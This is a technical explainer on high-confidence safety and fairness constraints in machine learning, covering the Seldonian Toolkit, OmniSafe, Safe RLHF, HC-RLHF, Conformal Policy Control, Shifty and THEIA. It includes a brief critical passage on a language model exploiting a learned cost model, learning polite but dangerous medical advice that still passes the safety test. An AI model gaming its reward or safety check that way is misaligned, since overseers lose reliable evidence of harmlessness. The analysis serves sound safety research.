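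A confidence bound based on Student's t doesn't use the largest possible value, but it can mislead when rare, heavily weighted episodes are missing from the sample. If the reward only measures harm, and so is never above zero, missing a heavily weighted bad episode will make the new policy look safer than it is.

The Engine also offers per-decision importance sampling, which users select by writing `J_pi_new_PDIS` in the constraint string. This method weights each reward using only the ratios up to the step where the reward occurs. In the example, a reward at the fifth step has a weight of at most 2.5, but one at the last step can still have a weight of 38.

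### What the Engine needs

For every step, the Engine needs the episode number, observation, action, reward, and the old policy's probability of choosing that action. Doctors rarely record such probabilities. If they always gave the same dose in the same situation, the records would contain no data on how other doses work in that situation. The method is better suited to software that already randomises its choices and logs the probabilities. Thomas and colleagues first developed such algorithms for digital marketing, with the single constraint that the new policy had to increase the expected return with high probability.

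The Engine requires episodes from one or more past policies, so it can't create an application's first policy. The user must also supply a policy class, which is code that turns the parameters θ into action probabilities. The toolkit provides examples to adapt.

Constraint strings for reinforcement learning can't select a group by sensitive attribute, according to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview. A hospital therefore can't write `(J_pi_new | [F])` to limit harm to women. A developer could work around this by adding a reward that equals the harm score for women and zero for men. If half of the patients are women, requiring women's average score to be at least −5.4 is the same as requiring this reward to average at least −2.7 across all patients.

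### The gridworld tutorial

Tutorial H tests the Engine on a grid of nine squares, where a program chooses among four moves at each step. The old policy chose every move with a probability of 0.25. Over 10,000 episodes, its average return was about −0.25, with γ = 0.9. The tutorial then generated 1,000 more episodes under this policy and asked for a new policy that satisfies

`J_pi_new_IS >= -0.25`

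with δ = 0.05. The new policy has one parameter for each combination of square and move, 36 in all. After only ten iterations of gradient descent, the Engine found a policy that passed the safety test.

The tutorial also reports 20 trials at each of ten sample sizes, from about 5 to 1,000 episodes, with each returned policy checked on 1,000 new episodes. The Engine returned a policy in every trial with about 1,000 episodes. No returned policy violated the constraint at any sample size, although 20 trials without a failure can't rule out a true failure rate of up to 14%. The tutorial warns that with about ten episodes or fewer, the failure rate could exceed δ because the algorithm is quasi-Seldonian.

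This test is easy because the new policy only has to perform as well as random moves. Even so, the data limit how far the new policy can depart from the old one. If a new policy always followed one route of four moves, about one random episode in 256 would match it and get a weight of 256, while every other episode would get a weight of zero. In a safety set of 600 episodes, only two or three would give any information about this policy.

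### Learning in a simulator

Most algorithms for safe reinforcement learning avoid this problem by trying each new policy in a simulator. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents a library from Peking University that collects dozens of these algorithms, along with a few that learn from recorded data.

The developer defines a cost for unsafe behaviour and limits its expected total per episode. Many of the algorithms enforce this limit with a Lagrange multiplier. *Lagrangian Methods*, a page in the OmniSafe library's documentation, claims that this makes an unsafe algorithm safe. It also warns that the cost can overshoot the limit, and that the constraint may stay violated if the multiplier starts too low or rises too slowly.

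OmniSafe's own results, in *On-Policy Algorithms*, support the warning. The table shows average rewards and costs after 10 million training steps, with a cost limit of 25. PPO is a common algorithm with no constraint, and PPOLag adds a multiplier to it. PPOEarlyTerminated ends an episode when the cost reaches the limit.

| Task | PPO reward / cost | PPOLag reward / cost | PPOEarlyTerminated reward / cost |
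|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAntVelocity | 5,978 / 958 | 3,262 / 12 | 2,802 / 0.2 |
| SafetyCarButton1 | 17.5 / 374 | 0.3 / 55.5 | 4.5 / 25.0 |
| SafetyPointButton1 | 27.0 / 152 | 4.6 / 20.8 | 7.5 / 24.3 |

PPOLag greatly reduced the cost in all three tasks, but in SafetyCarButton1 the cost was still more than twice the limit, and the car earned almost no reward. Across all 14 tasks, PPOLag's average cost exceeded the limit of 25 in six. PPOEarlyTerminated stayed within the limit in every task. In five of them its cost was exactly 25 with no variation, which suggests that the cost stayed down because episodes were stopped, not because the agent behaved safely. Unlike a simulated car, a car on a road may have no safe way to stop.

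OmniSafe therefore tries to keep the expected cost below a limit, but it has no δ or final safety test. A developer could add a test by running the finished policy in many new simulated episodes and computing an upper bound on its average cost. This wouldn't need importance sampling, but the result would apply only to the simulator.

### Reward and cost models for language models

Chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a language model's replies more useful and less harmful. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the observation and the whole reply is a single action, so each episode has one step.

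The reward comes from a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r, chosen so that

Pr(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, for example, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

When a single score combines helpfulness and harmlessness, training may improve one while worsening the other. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and used the first to train a reward model and the second to train a cost model. It then trained the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below zero, using a Lagrange multiplier on the cost. A further limit kept the language model close to its starting version.

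The limit applies to an average, as with the insulin score, so a model can meet it and still give a few very harmful replies. Safe RLHF also has no final test of whether the trained model meets the limit on new prompts.

### Adding a Seldonian safety test

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added such a test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into candidate data and safety data. The trained model writes a reply to each safety prompt, and the cost model scores the reply. The method returns the language model only if a Student's t upper bound on the average cost is low enough. It doesn't need importance sampling, because the developer can give the old prompts to the new model.

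Candidate selection uses a stricter limit than the safety test:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of the costs) ≤ τ

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n_safety

Here τ is the user's limit, which is zero or lower, and B is the number of replies in a training batch. The first term in K allows for noise in the batch, and the second is the doubled interval from the Engine's candidate selection. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 5, with δ = 0.1, τ = 0, 128 replies in a batch and 4,000 safety prompts. The average cost must then be about −2.5 or lower during training, but only about −0.1 or lower in the safety test.

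Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, with δ = 0.1. They used the same human preference data as Safe RLHF. They ran two tests of the safety constraint:

- In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, each with 1,000 resampled prompts and τ = 0, every candidate passed the safety test and none violated the limit on a large held-out dataset.
- With LLaMA3.2-3B, they tried five limits from 0 down to −12, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial.

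With no failures in thirty trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. However, the trials don't show that the safety test can catch a bad model, because no candidate failed it.

An OpenAI model also compared replies to 100 new prompts from the two versions of LLaMA3.2-3B. It judged HC-RLHF's reply more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. For harmlessness, the result was 46 to 29, a difference that is only borderline statistically significant. The safety test can't explain either advantage, because it only accepts or rejects a finished model. The stricter limit during training may explain the improvement in harmlessness.

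The paper links to public code that builds on the Safe RLHF code. The published pseudocode leaves τ out of the safety test. If τ is below zero, developers who write their own version need to subtract it from each score before computing the bound.

### What the test certifies

The safety test checks the average score from a learned cost model, so passing it doesn't guarantee that the replies are harmless. If the cost model gives low scores to polite but dangerous medical advice, training may push the language model towards such advice, and the language model will still pass the test. Testing on new prompts doesn't help, because the same cost model scores the replies. Chittepu and colleagues also used this cost model to count failures, so their failure rate of zero doesn't account for the cost model's mistakes.

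The limit of zero has no fixed meaning either, because HC-RLHF's cost model learns only from comparisons, which depend on the difference between two scores. Costs of 3 and 1 lead to the same prediction as costs of −7 and −9, since both pairs differ by 2. Subtracting 10 from every cost would therefore fit the human judgements equally well, but it could make a failing model pass the safety test. Safe RLHF reduced this problem with extra training terms that raised the costs of harmful replies and lowered those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. To choose a meaningful limit τ, a developer would have to check the scores of replies that people had labelled as harmful or harmless.

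*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents POSTPI, an algorithm that uses preference data to limit to δ the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one. Here "worse" means earning less of the true reward behind people's preferences, which nobody observes directly. The guarantee makes POSTPI safe only relative to the initial policy, which may itself be harmful. The paper tests the algorithm on simulated control tasks, not on language models.

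### Staying close to a safe policy

*Conformal Policy Control* starts from a policy that the user already considers safe and limits how far a new policy can depart from it. For each action, it takes the smaller of

π_new(action) and β × π_safe(action),

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β keeps the policy close to the safe one, while a large β lets it follow the new one.

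Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses A 20% of the time and B 80%. A causes a violation in 5% of cases and B in 30%, so the safe policy's violation rate is 7.5% and the new policy's is 25%. If the user accepts 20%, β can be as high as 3. The smaller of the new policy's probability and three times the safe policy's probability is then 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 40% and 60%, and the violation rate is exactly 20%.

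The method estimates these violation rates from the safe policy's records by importance sampling, allowing for the possibility that the next case has the worst possible loss. It tries increasing values of β and stops before the estimated rate exceeds the user's limit. The cap on β also keeps the importance weights from becoming too large. A developer can apply the chosen policy by generating actions and randomly rejecting some of them. This takes more computation for each decision but no retraining, even if the user later changes the limit.

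The guarantee covers the average loss rather than the probability δ of a bad policy, and it allows the average to exceed the limit by an amount that depends on how much β changes when one record changes. It also assumes exact importance weights, which take too much computation to calculate in practice, so the software approximates them.

In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial version of a molecular design problem. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept the violation rate near the chosen limit, and with limits above 60% it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment reduced false claims in medical answers using a related method, which removes doubtful claims from finished answers without changing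 the policy that generated them.

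## Which models and data do the libraries exclude?

Suppose the bank already predicts repayment with a random forest and wants to keep it. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's home page, the current version supports only parametric models, which rules out random forests and support vector machines. The code now includes a limited form of random forest, but most of the restriction remains. The restriction comes from candidate selection, not the safety test, which can check almost any model.

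### Why the search needs a list of numbers

Candidate selection tries many values of θ, so the Engine must be able to calculate a model's predictions for any θ. The Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.models.models.BinaryLogisticRegressionModel* page shows the usual form, a function `predict(theta, X)` that takes the parameters and the applicants' details and returns each applicant's probability. A weighted sum or a neural network fits this form because its structure stays the same when θ changes.

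A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to an applicant, such as whether their income is above $40,000, until they reach a leaf, which holds a probability of repayment. Training uses the data to choose which tests to apply and how many, so the Engine has no fixed list of numbers to adjust.

The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian Engine documentation* lists no ready-made class for support vector machines with either straight or curved boundaries. A support vector machine with a straight boundary is a weighted sum, which a developer could write as a parametric model. One with a curved boundary compares each new applicant with stored training examples, whose number depends on the data.

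The Engine's random forest avoids the problem by keeping the trees' questions fixed. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's *seldonian.models.trees.skrandomforest_model.SeldonianRandomForest* page, the software builds an ordinary forest with scikit-learn, a popular Python library, and then adjusts only the leaf probabilities. The toolkit's *SeldonianDecisionTree* class does the same for a single tree.

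Suppose the bank has a tree with three leaves and wants the average probabilities for men and women to differ by at most 0.15.

| Leaf | Share of men | Share of women | Original probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 50% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Middle income | 30% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Low income | 20% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The original predictions average 0.69 for men and 0.51 for women, a gap of 0.18. The adjustment reduces the gap to 0.15 by giving high and low earners more similar predictions, which makes the tree less accurate. A tree that split on debts instead of income might have a smaller gap before adjustment, but the Engine can't search for one. If the bank approves everyone with a prediction above 0.5, the adjustment changes no decisions, and the bank still approves 80% of men and 50% of women.

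### Testing a model that the Engine did not train

The safety test needs only a model's predictions on the safety data. The bank could train any kind of forest or support vector machine on the candidate data, or buy a credit score from a company that keeps its formula secret, and then compute the same upper bound. The guarantee would be just as good, as long as nobody used the safety data to build, choose or tune the model.

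The Engine has no built-in option to run only the safety test on an existing model, but a developer could probably add one in a few lines of code. According to the Seldonian Toolkit's overview, every supervised model must inherit from a base class for classification or regression. A developer could write such a class with a `predict` function that ignores θ and returns the existing model's predictions, then run only the safety test. The bank would lose the constrained search, so a forest trained purely for accuracy might fail the test, and the Engine could not improve it.

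Fairlearn's reductions method can constrain an ordinary random forest, although the bank would have to add its own safety test. The method trains a new forest in every round, so the splits in the trees can change in response to the constraint.

Cooper has nearly the opposite restriction. It accepts almost any constraint and any PyTorch network, but it needs gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which an ordinary decision forest doesn't have. Gallego-Posada and colleagues recommend Cooper only where no specialised algorithm exists. For convex problems, such as logistic regression with a limit on the size of its weights, they suggest CVXPY, which converts the problem to a standard form and passes it to an established solver.

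The Engine's own support for scikit-learn is limited to a base class and a template for linear regression. For any other scikit-learn model, the developer has to write code that reads and replaces the model's parameters and calculates slopes. The black-box search does not need slopes, but it becomes impractical for a model with many thousands of parameters.

### Preparing the data file

For supervised learning, the Seldonian Toolkit expects a comma-separated file with these properties:

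- Every value is a number, or an array of numbers such as an image. The user has to convert categories like "self-employed" into numbers first.
- The file has no header row.
- Each sensitive attribute is one-hot encoded, which means that every group has its own column of ones and zeros.
- Only one column holds the label.
- The file contains all the records, because the Engine makes the candidate and safety split itself.

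A separate metadata file in JSON, a common text format, names the columns. For the bank, the first two rows of data and the metadata might be:

```
1,0,42000,8000,1
0,1,35000,3000,1
```

```json
{"regime": "supervised_learning",
 "sub_regime": "classification",
 "columns": ["M", "F", "income", "debts", "repaid"],
 "label_column": "repaid",
 "sensitive_columns": ["M", "F"]}
```

According to its overview, the Seldonian Toolkit allows only one label, so a single model can't predict both default and early repayment. However, the toolkit's *SupervisedMetaData* class accepts a list of label names.

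If the bank codes salaried, self-employed and unemployed as 1, 2 and 3, a weighted-sum model has to place self-employment exactly halfway between the other two. Giving each category its own column avoids this.

Because the data file has no header, users can't tell from the file alone whether its columns have been mixed up. The columns are swapped in the Seldonian Toolkit's face-recognition example. Its labels are 0 for male and 1 for female, but the code copies them unchanged into column M, so M marks the women and F marks the men. The error does no harm there because the constraint treats both groups alike, but a minimum accuracy set only for women would have applied to the men instead.

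Reinforcement learning uses a different file, with one row per time step. For other kinds of data, the Engine has a "custom regime". The Seldonian Toolkit's example of this regime, the *seldonian.models.custom_text_model.CustomTextModel* class, takes samples of three text characters, converts them to numbers and multiplies these by θ.

AIF360 similarly requires an entirely numerical data table, and users must remove missing values beforehand. It also accepts a weight for each record, which its reweighing method needs.

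### Where the documentation is out of date

The toolkit's documentation comes from different stages of its development, so a user may rule out a feature that already exists.

| Feature | Earlier description | Changelog and code |
|---|---|---|
| Random forests | Home page: unsupported | Supported, but only leaf probabilities change |
| More than two classes | Loan tutorial: planned for "the near future" | Supported |
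| TensorFlow models | Hoag and colleagues, 2023: in progress | Supported |
| Sensitive attributes in reinforcement learning | Overview: group constraints unavailable | Datasets can include the attributes |

The Seldonian Toolkit's changelog lists all four additions without dates. The last addition may have made the overview's ban on group constraints for policies outdated.

There is strong evidence that the Seldonian Toolkit supports multi-class classification, because its code includes a model, a loss function and a base node type for it. The toolkit's *seldonian.parse_tree.nodes.MultiClassBaseNode* page explains how to write the constraints. Class numbers start at 0, and `FPR_[0]` is the rate at which the model predicts class 0 for records that belong to another class. If a bank sorts applicants into low, medium and high risk, `FPR_[2] <= 0.1` lets the model label at most 10% of low- and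 medium-risk applicants as high risk. The node also accepts sensitive attributes, so the bank can apply a limit to one group.

### Small groups

The Engine can limit errors for people who belong to two groups at once, such as women of one race, but it may have very few of them to test. Suppose the bank has 2,000 safety records and 5% of them belong to racial group R1. That is 100 people, of whom 50 are women. If 30 of those women repaid, only those 30 count toward the constraint

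`(FNR | [F,R1]) <= 0.2`

which limits how often the model refuses women in this group who would have repaid. The table shows what happens with δ = 0.05 if the test counts yes-or-no decisions.

| Bound | Most wrongful refusals allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 10% | Chance of passing if it is just over 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | None would pass, even with 0 refusals | 0% | 0% |
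| Clopper–Pearson | 2 of 30 | 41% | 4% |
| Student's t | 3 of 30 | 65% | 12% |

Hoeffding's inequality would need at least 38 women even if the model made no mistakes. Student's t passes a good model more often, but it also passes a bad one 12% of the time, more than twice the rate the bank accepted. The Engine uses Student's t, so its guarantee is weakest for the groups with the fewest people.

The problem grows quickly as the bank adds attributes. Two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, so 2,000 records would contain an average of 25 people per combination, and some combinations would have no one. Training is also difficult because a batch of 237 records, the size in the toolkit's face example, would contain three or four of the women who count toward the constraint above, and occasionally none.

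Merging small groups gives the test more people, but it can hide a problem that affects only one group. A better remedy is to collect extra safety records from the small group. A bound on the error rate within a group needs a random sample of that group, but the group's share of the file doesn't matter. However, the extra records would distort any statistic that covers all applicants, such as the overall approval rate.

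### Ages, blanks and unrecorded groups

The Seldonian Toolkit selects groups only through columns of ones and zeros, so users must divide age into bands, and their choice of bands affects the result. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60, and approval rates rise steadily from 30% at age 20 to 70% at age 60. Splitting applicants at age 40 gives two bands with average rates of 40% and 60%, a gap of 20 points. Four ten-year bands have average rates from 35% to 65%, a gap of 30 points, but each band has half as many people, so the confidence intervals are wider.

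A developer could avoid age bands by writing a custom measure function that multiplies each prediction by the applicant's age minus the average age. The mean of these products is the covariance, which is zero if predictions have no overall upward or downward trend with age. A model with zero covariance could still refuse both the youngest and the oldest applicants.

Missing answers are harder to deal with. If an applicant doesn't state their sex, the bank can put zeros in both the M and F columns. The Engine can still learn from the record, but the constraint ignores it. Suppose one woman in five leaves the question blank, and the model approves 58% of men, 45% of the women who answer, and 25% of the women who don't. The safety data will show a gap of about 13 points, which is within the bank's limit, but the true approval rate for women is 41% and the true gap is 17 points. Dropping the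 incomplete records would produce the same error. A third column for "not stated" would at least let the bank check how the model treats these applicants.

If the bank has no record of sex, it can't calculate either group's rate. Guessing each person's sex from other details usually makes the gap look smaller. If there are equal numbers of men and women, and the guesses are right 80% of the time regardless of the bank's decision, a true gap of 25 points would look like 15. The safety test's result would then apply only to the gap between the guessed groups.

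### Training only the last layer of a face classifier

Large neural networks meet the Engine's requirement for a parametric model, but constraining all of their parameters takes a lot of computation. Candidate selection takes more computation as the constraints become more numerous and complex, and developers often repeat the whole process to tune its settings. In one tutorial, the Seldonian Toolkit team reduces the computation by constraining only a network's final layer.

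The network classifies photos of faces as male or female. The team used 23,700 images from a public dataset called UTKFace, each 48 pixels wide and 48 high. The constraint required the lower of the two groups' accuracies to be at least 80% of the higher, with δ = 0.05:

`min((ACC | [M])/(ACC | [F]), (ACC | [F])/(ACC | [M])) >= 0.8`

The early layers of an image network usually detect simple features such as edges, which later layers combine into more complex shapes. The team's conjecture is that these early layers rarely need to change to satisfy a constraint. The method has five steps:

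1. Shuffle the images and split them in half, with 11,850 in each part.
2. Train the whole network on the first half, without any constraint. In the tutorial, the network then classified 86% of the second half correctly.
3. Remove the final layer, called the head. What remains is the body, which turns each image into 256 numbers, or features.
4. Pass all 23,700 images through the body and save their features, keeping the two halves in order.
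5. Give the features to the Engine as its dataset, and train a new head under the constraint. The first half becomes the candidate data and the second half the safety data.

The Engine doesn't shuffle the records before splitting them, so setting the safety share to 0.5 reproduces the original split. The new head is a linear model that starts untrained. It passed the safety test after 1,200 iterations, which took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

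According to the tutorial, the head has 256 parameters, but in the code it has 514, because it has two outputs, each with 256 weights and a constant. The full network has 147,682 parameters, so the Engine had to adjust only about 0.35% of them. If the network had more layers, training the body would take longer, but the constrained step would take about as long as before.

### Why safety images must not train the body

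The body is part of the finished model, even though the Engine never changes it. If the body trained on the safety images, it could memorise details of those faces and make the model look better in the test than it is.

Suppose the model correctly classifies 90% of new male faces and 70% of new female faces. The ratio of female to male accuracy is 0.78, which violates the constraint. On faces that the body has memorised, the model might be right 98% of the time for both groups, for a ratio of 1. A safety test that used those faces would pass a model that it should reject.

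The tutorial's first run avoids this. The body is trained on the candidate images, which does not invalidate the guarantee but may make candidate selection too optimistic, because the head learns from features of faces that the body was trained on. A developer who keeps getting NSF could train the body on one part of the candidate data and the head on another.

The published code also mistakenly leaves the body in PyTorch's training mode when it converts the images to features. In that mode, some layers rescale each image's values using the average and spread of the 100 images in its batch. Each face's 256 features then depend slightly on the other 99 faces, so the safety records aren't fully independent, and the finished model may behave differently on a single photo. Switching the body to evaluation mode before step 4 fixes both problems.

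If someone else trained the network and the developer has the original training images, those can serve as candidate data, but the safety data must be new images. If the developer has none of the training images, any new images can serve as either candidate or safety data. It may be impossible to find out whether a network downloaded from the internet was trained on a public dataset, so photos the developer has collected privately are safer to use as safety data.

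### Was the small head as good as the full network?

In an earlier example, the Seldonian Toolkit team constrained the whole network on the same images. They ran 40 trials at each of 15 sample sizes. The Engine returned no solution with about 64 images or fewer and needed roughly 10,000 to return one every time. None of its networks violated the constraint, and with enough data their accuracy came within about 4% of the unconstrained network's. The unconstrained network often violated the constraint, and more data didn't reduce the violations.

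The introduction and summary of the Seldonian Toolkit's head-only tutorial claim that training only the head gives results as accurate and reliable as training the full network. The team has since greyed out the comparison behind that claim and added a disclaimer. The chart plots both sets of results by number of images, but it doesn't count the images used to train the body. At the smallest sample size, the head seems to have learned from about 24 images, but its features came from a body trained on 11,850.

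In the code, the Experiments library draws each trial's data at random from all 23,700 images, half of which were used to train the network's body. About half of each trial's safety records therefore break the tutorial's own rule. The published code also measures accuracy inconsistently. The head-only code counts correct classifications, while the full-network code averages the probability given to the right answer.

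The tutorial therefore shows that a constrained head can train quickly and pass a properly separated safety test once. It doesn't show how accurate the head is compared with a fully constrained network, or how often the head would violate the limit. The experiment had only ten trials per sample size. Even in a sound experiment, ten trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

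If the body's features contain little information about women's faces, a new head can't recover it. If accuracy were 90% for men and 70% for women, the head might be able to satisfy the constraint only by misclassifying more men, until their accuracy fell to 87.5%. The team acknowledges that the final layer may have too few parameters in some networks, and that the best place to split probably depends on the problem. Including more layers in the head provides more parameters to adjust to meet the constraint, but requires more computation.

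Computing time matters most when a developer wants to estimate failure rates. The 60 head-only runs took five to ten minutes on a Mac with seven processor cores. The team describes the full-network experiment as very slow; it needed 600 constrained runs with only one graphics processor available.

### Software versions and maintenance

A January 2024 listing gives the Engine's version as 0.8.11, but there may be later releases. Under the project's numbering rule, described in *Core library for Seldonian algorithms*, any version that starts with 0 is a pre-release. A bank that uses the Engine should record the exact version, because a later one may change how the code works.

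Cooper supports Python 3.9 to 3.11 and PyTorch 1.13 to 2.3, according to the April 2025 paper by Gallego-Posada and colleagues. Teams using newer versions of either should test Cooper before building on it.

The table compares the libraries as of October 2026. Its last column gives the latest dated release, code change or publication for each one.

| Library | Models | Tasks | Sensitive attributes | Held-out guarantee | Software | Latest date |
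|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian Engine | Parametric models; trees through their leaves | Classification, regression, reinforcement learning | One-hot columns | Yes, approximate | Python 3 with NumPy, PyTorch, TensorFlow or wrapped scikit-learn models | Version 0.8.11, January 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Models that accept example weights; any scored classifier for thresholds | Two-class classification, regression | Column of group labels | No | Python, scikit-learn-style models | Version 0.14.0, June 2026 |
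| AI Fairness 360 | Depends on the method | Mainly classification | Numerical columns without blanks | No | Python, with optional components | First release, 2018 |
| OxonFair | Any scored classifier | Classification | Column of group labels | No | Python | Paper, 2024 |
| TFCO | Models trained by gradient descent | Mainly classification | Subsets defined in code | No | TensorFlow | Code change, July 2021; no longer actively maintained |
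| Cooper | Models trained by gradient descent | Any with a computable loss | Defined in code | No | Python 3.9–3.11, PyTorch 1.13–2.3 | Described as actively maintained, April 2025 |
| OmniSafe | Policies | Reinforcement learning | None built in | No | PyTorch | Paper, 2023 |
| HC-RLHF code | Language models | Learning from human feedback | None built in | Yes, approximate, for a learned cost score | Builds on the Safe RLHF code | Paper, 2025 |

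## Does the guarantee hold once the model is in use?

Suppose the bank's model passes its safety test in one city, and the bank starts using it in another. The model approves 60% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, whatever their sex. The only difference between the cities is how many men and women have salaried jobs.

| | Salaried, men | Salaried, women | Approved, men | Approved, women | Gap |
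|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city | 55% | 45% | 42% | 38% | 4 points |
| Second city | 75% | 30% | 50% | 32% | 18 points |

The same model meets the 15-point limit in the first city and exceeds it in the second. The Seldonian Toolkit's face-recognition example limits the guarantee to new data "from the same distribution as the training data". More safety data from the first city would only make the estimate of the 4-point gap there more precise.

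A change in the ratio of men to women would not by itself change the gap. If 80% of the second city's applicants were men but the mix of jobs within each sex stayed the same, the gap would still be 4 points. Such a change could affect whether the model meets a limit on the overall refusal rate, because that rate combines both sexes.

### Correcting for a demographic shift

Stephen Giguere and colleagues addressed this problem in 2022 with Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms. They define a demographic shift as a change in the population that comes entirely from a change in how common each value of one variable is. In the bank's case, the variable combines sex and employment and has four values. The user must name the variable and give either the new share of each value or a range for each share. *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, 2023),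 which reports a rerun of the Shifty experiments, calls these two cases known and unknown shift.

If the bank knows the new shares, it can give each safety record a weight:

weight = share in the new population / share in the old population

A salaried man gets a weight of 0.75/0.55 = 1.36 and a self-employed man 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. A salaried woman gets 0.67 and a self-employed woman 1.27. The weighted approval rates in the first city's data are then 50% for men and 32% for women, the same as in the second city. The safety test computes confidence intervals for these weighted averages, so it can reject the model before anyone in the second city applies.

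Weighting also makes the intervals wider. A weighted approval for a man can be as high as 1.36 instead of 1, so Hoeffding's margin grows by the same factor. With 1,000 people per group, the upper bound on the gap rises from 0.134 to about 0.30. Most of the increase comes from the larger gap, and the rest from the wider margins. If a type of applicant makes up 5% of the old population and 20% of the new one, its weight is 4, and getting the same margin from Hoeffding's inequality takes 16 times as much data.

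If the bank knows only ranges, the bound has to cover every mix within them. Suppose it believes that 65% to 80% of men and 25% to 45% of women in the second city have salaried jobs. In the worst case, 80% of men and 25% of women have them, and the gap is 22 points. Candidate selection then has to find a model that depends less on employment. A model that approved 50% of salaried and 30% of self-employed applicants would have a worst-case gap of 11 points, before any allowance for sampling error, but it would probably predict repayment less well.

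Choosing the wrong variable can make the correction useless. If the bank names employment alone, Shifty assumes that the proportion of men among salaried applicants stays the same. With equal numbers of men and women in both cities, the overall share of salaried applicants rises only from 50% to 52.5%, so the weights barely differ from 1 and the predicted gap stays at 4 points. The method also assumes that people of each type are otherwise the same in both cities. If self-employed applicants in the second city have lower incomes, the model may approve fewer than 20% of them, and weighting by sex and employment will not reveal the difference.

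Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census incomes and Brazilian student records. Many fairness guarantees that assume an unchanged population failed in their experiments. They claim that Shifty's guarantees still hold when the population changes, with no loss of performance, given enough training data. The amount of data matters for a bank with a few hundred records, because smaller samples give wider confidence intervals.

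Shifty exists as research code. Buchner and colleagues needed only small adjustments to the published code to rerun the experiments. Hoag and colleagues mentioned the method in 2023 as a possible extension of the Seldonian Toolkit, and the toolkit's home page lists it among research papers rather than software features. A developer could probably add the known-shift version to the Engine with a custom measure function that multiplies each record's value by its weight. The version that handles ranges would take more work, because the bound must hold for every mix within them.

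If the bank already receives applications in the second city, a simpler option is to run the finished model on a random sample of them and calculate new bounds. Checking a limit on approval rates doesn't require repayment outcomes, so the bank can do this before it lends any money there. For equalized odds, it would have to wait until the loans came due, and it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid.

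### When decisions change people's lives

The bank's decisions can also affect the applicants. Suppose repaying a loan raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. To narrow the gap in approval rates, the bank approves more women, and 70% of these additional borrowers repay. Their scores change by 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 150 = −10 points on average. The model now meets the limit on the gap, but it has lowered the average credit score of the women it was supposed to help.

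Weber, Metevier and colleagues, in *Beyond Prediction* (2025), call such effects repercussions. According to them, earlier methods for controlling repercussions need a formula that describes how predictions affect people. Their algorithm, THEIA, needs only records from a model that is already in use. Each record contains the person's details, the correct label, the old model's prediction and the observed repercussion R, a number that is lower when the result is better. The constraint is

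g(θ) = (average R under the new model within a group) − τ,

where τ is the highest average the user will accept.

The records cover only outcomes under the old model, so THEIA reweights them by importance sampling, as the Engine does for policies. Suppose the old model approved similar applicants 25% of the time. Those it approved missed an average of 2 bills the following year, and those it refused missed 5, so the overall average was 4.25. A new model would approve half of them. Applicants the old model approved get a weight of 0.5/0.25 = 2, and those it refused get 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, so the estimated average under the new model is 3.5 missed bills.

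Each person gets only one prediction, so the weights don't multiply as they do in long episodes. They can still become large if the new model differs greatly from the old one. THEIA's confidence intervals then widen and it tends to reject the new model, so the models it accepts tend to be fairly close to the old one.

The rest of the algorithm resembles the Engine. The experiments used 60% of the data for candidate selection and 40% for the safety test. In the UMass test, the simpler algorithm's solution rate levelled off at about 80%. To address this weakness, THEIA requires the predicted bound to be below zero by a margin that stays the same as the data grow. Weber and colleagues prove that the probability of returning an acceptable model approaches 100% with more data, as long as some model does better than the constraint requires.

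### What THEIA assumes

The old model must have had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make. Weber and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy, because standard classifiers give every label a probability above zero. But the bank approves everyone whose predicted probability is above one half and refuses everyone else, so it has the same problem as doctors who always give the same dose. To use THEIA, the bank would have to randomise some of its decisions and record the probabilities.

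A prediction must also have the same effect whichever model makes it. This could fail if loan officers followed the new model's advice but had often overruled the old one. The records must also be independent. This is doubtful for one of the paper's examples, a social media platform that wants to limit political polarisation, because showing a post to one user can change what that user writes to others.

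### Foster care and lending

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on two sets of real records. The first describes young people in US foster care, and the model predicts who will have a full-time job after leaving the programme. The second covers 250,000 people who requested loans, and the model predicts who will be more than 90 days late with a payment. In both experiments, the new model's average repercussion had to be no worse than the old model's observed average for each of two groups, defined by race in the first and by age in the second. Each constraint had δ = 0.1, and each experiment had 500 trials.

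| | Foster care | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| THEIA's models that violated a constraint | None | None |
| Share of data needed to return any models | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Share needed to return models consistently | 12.5%, for a 90% solution rate | 0.4%, for a 100% solution rate |

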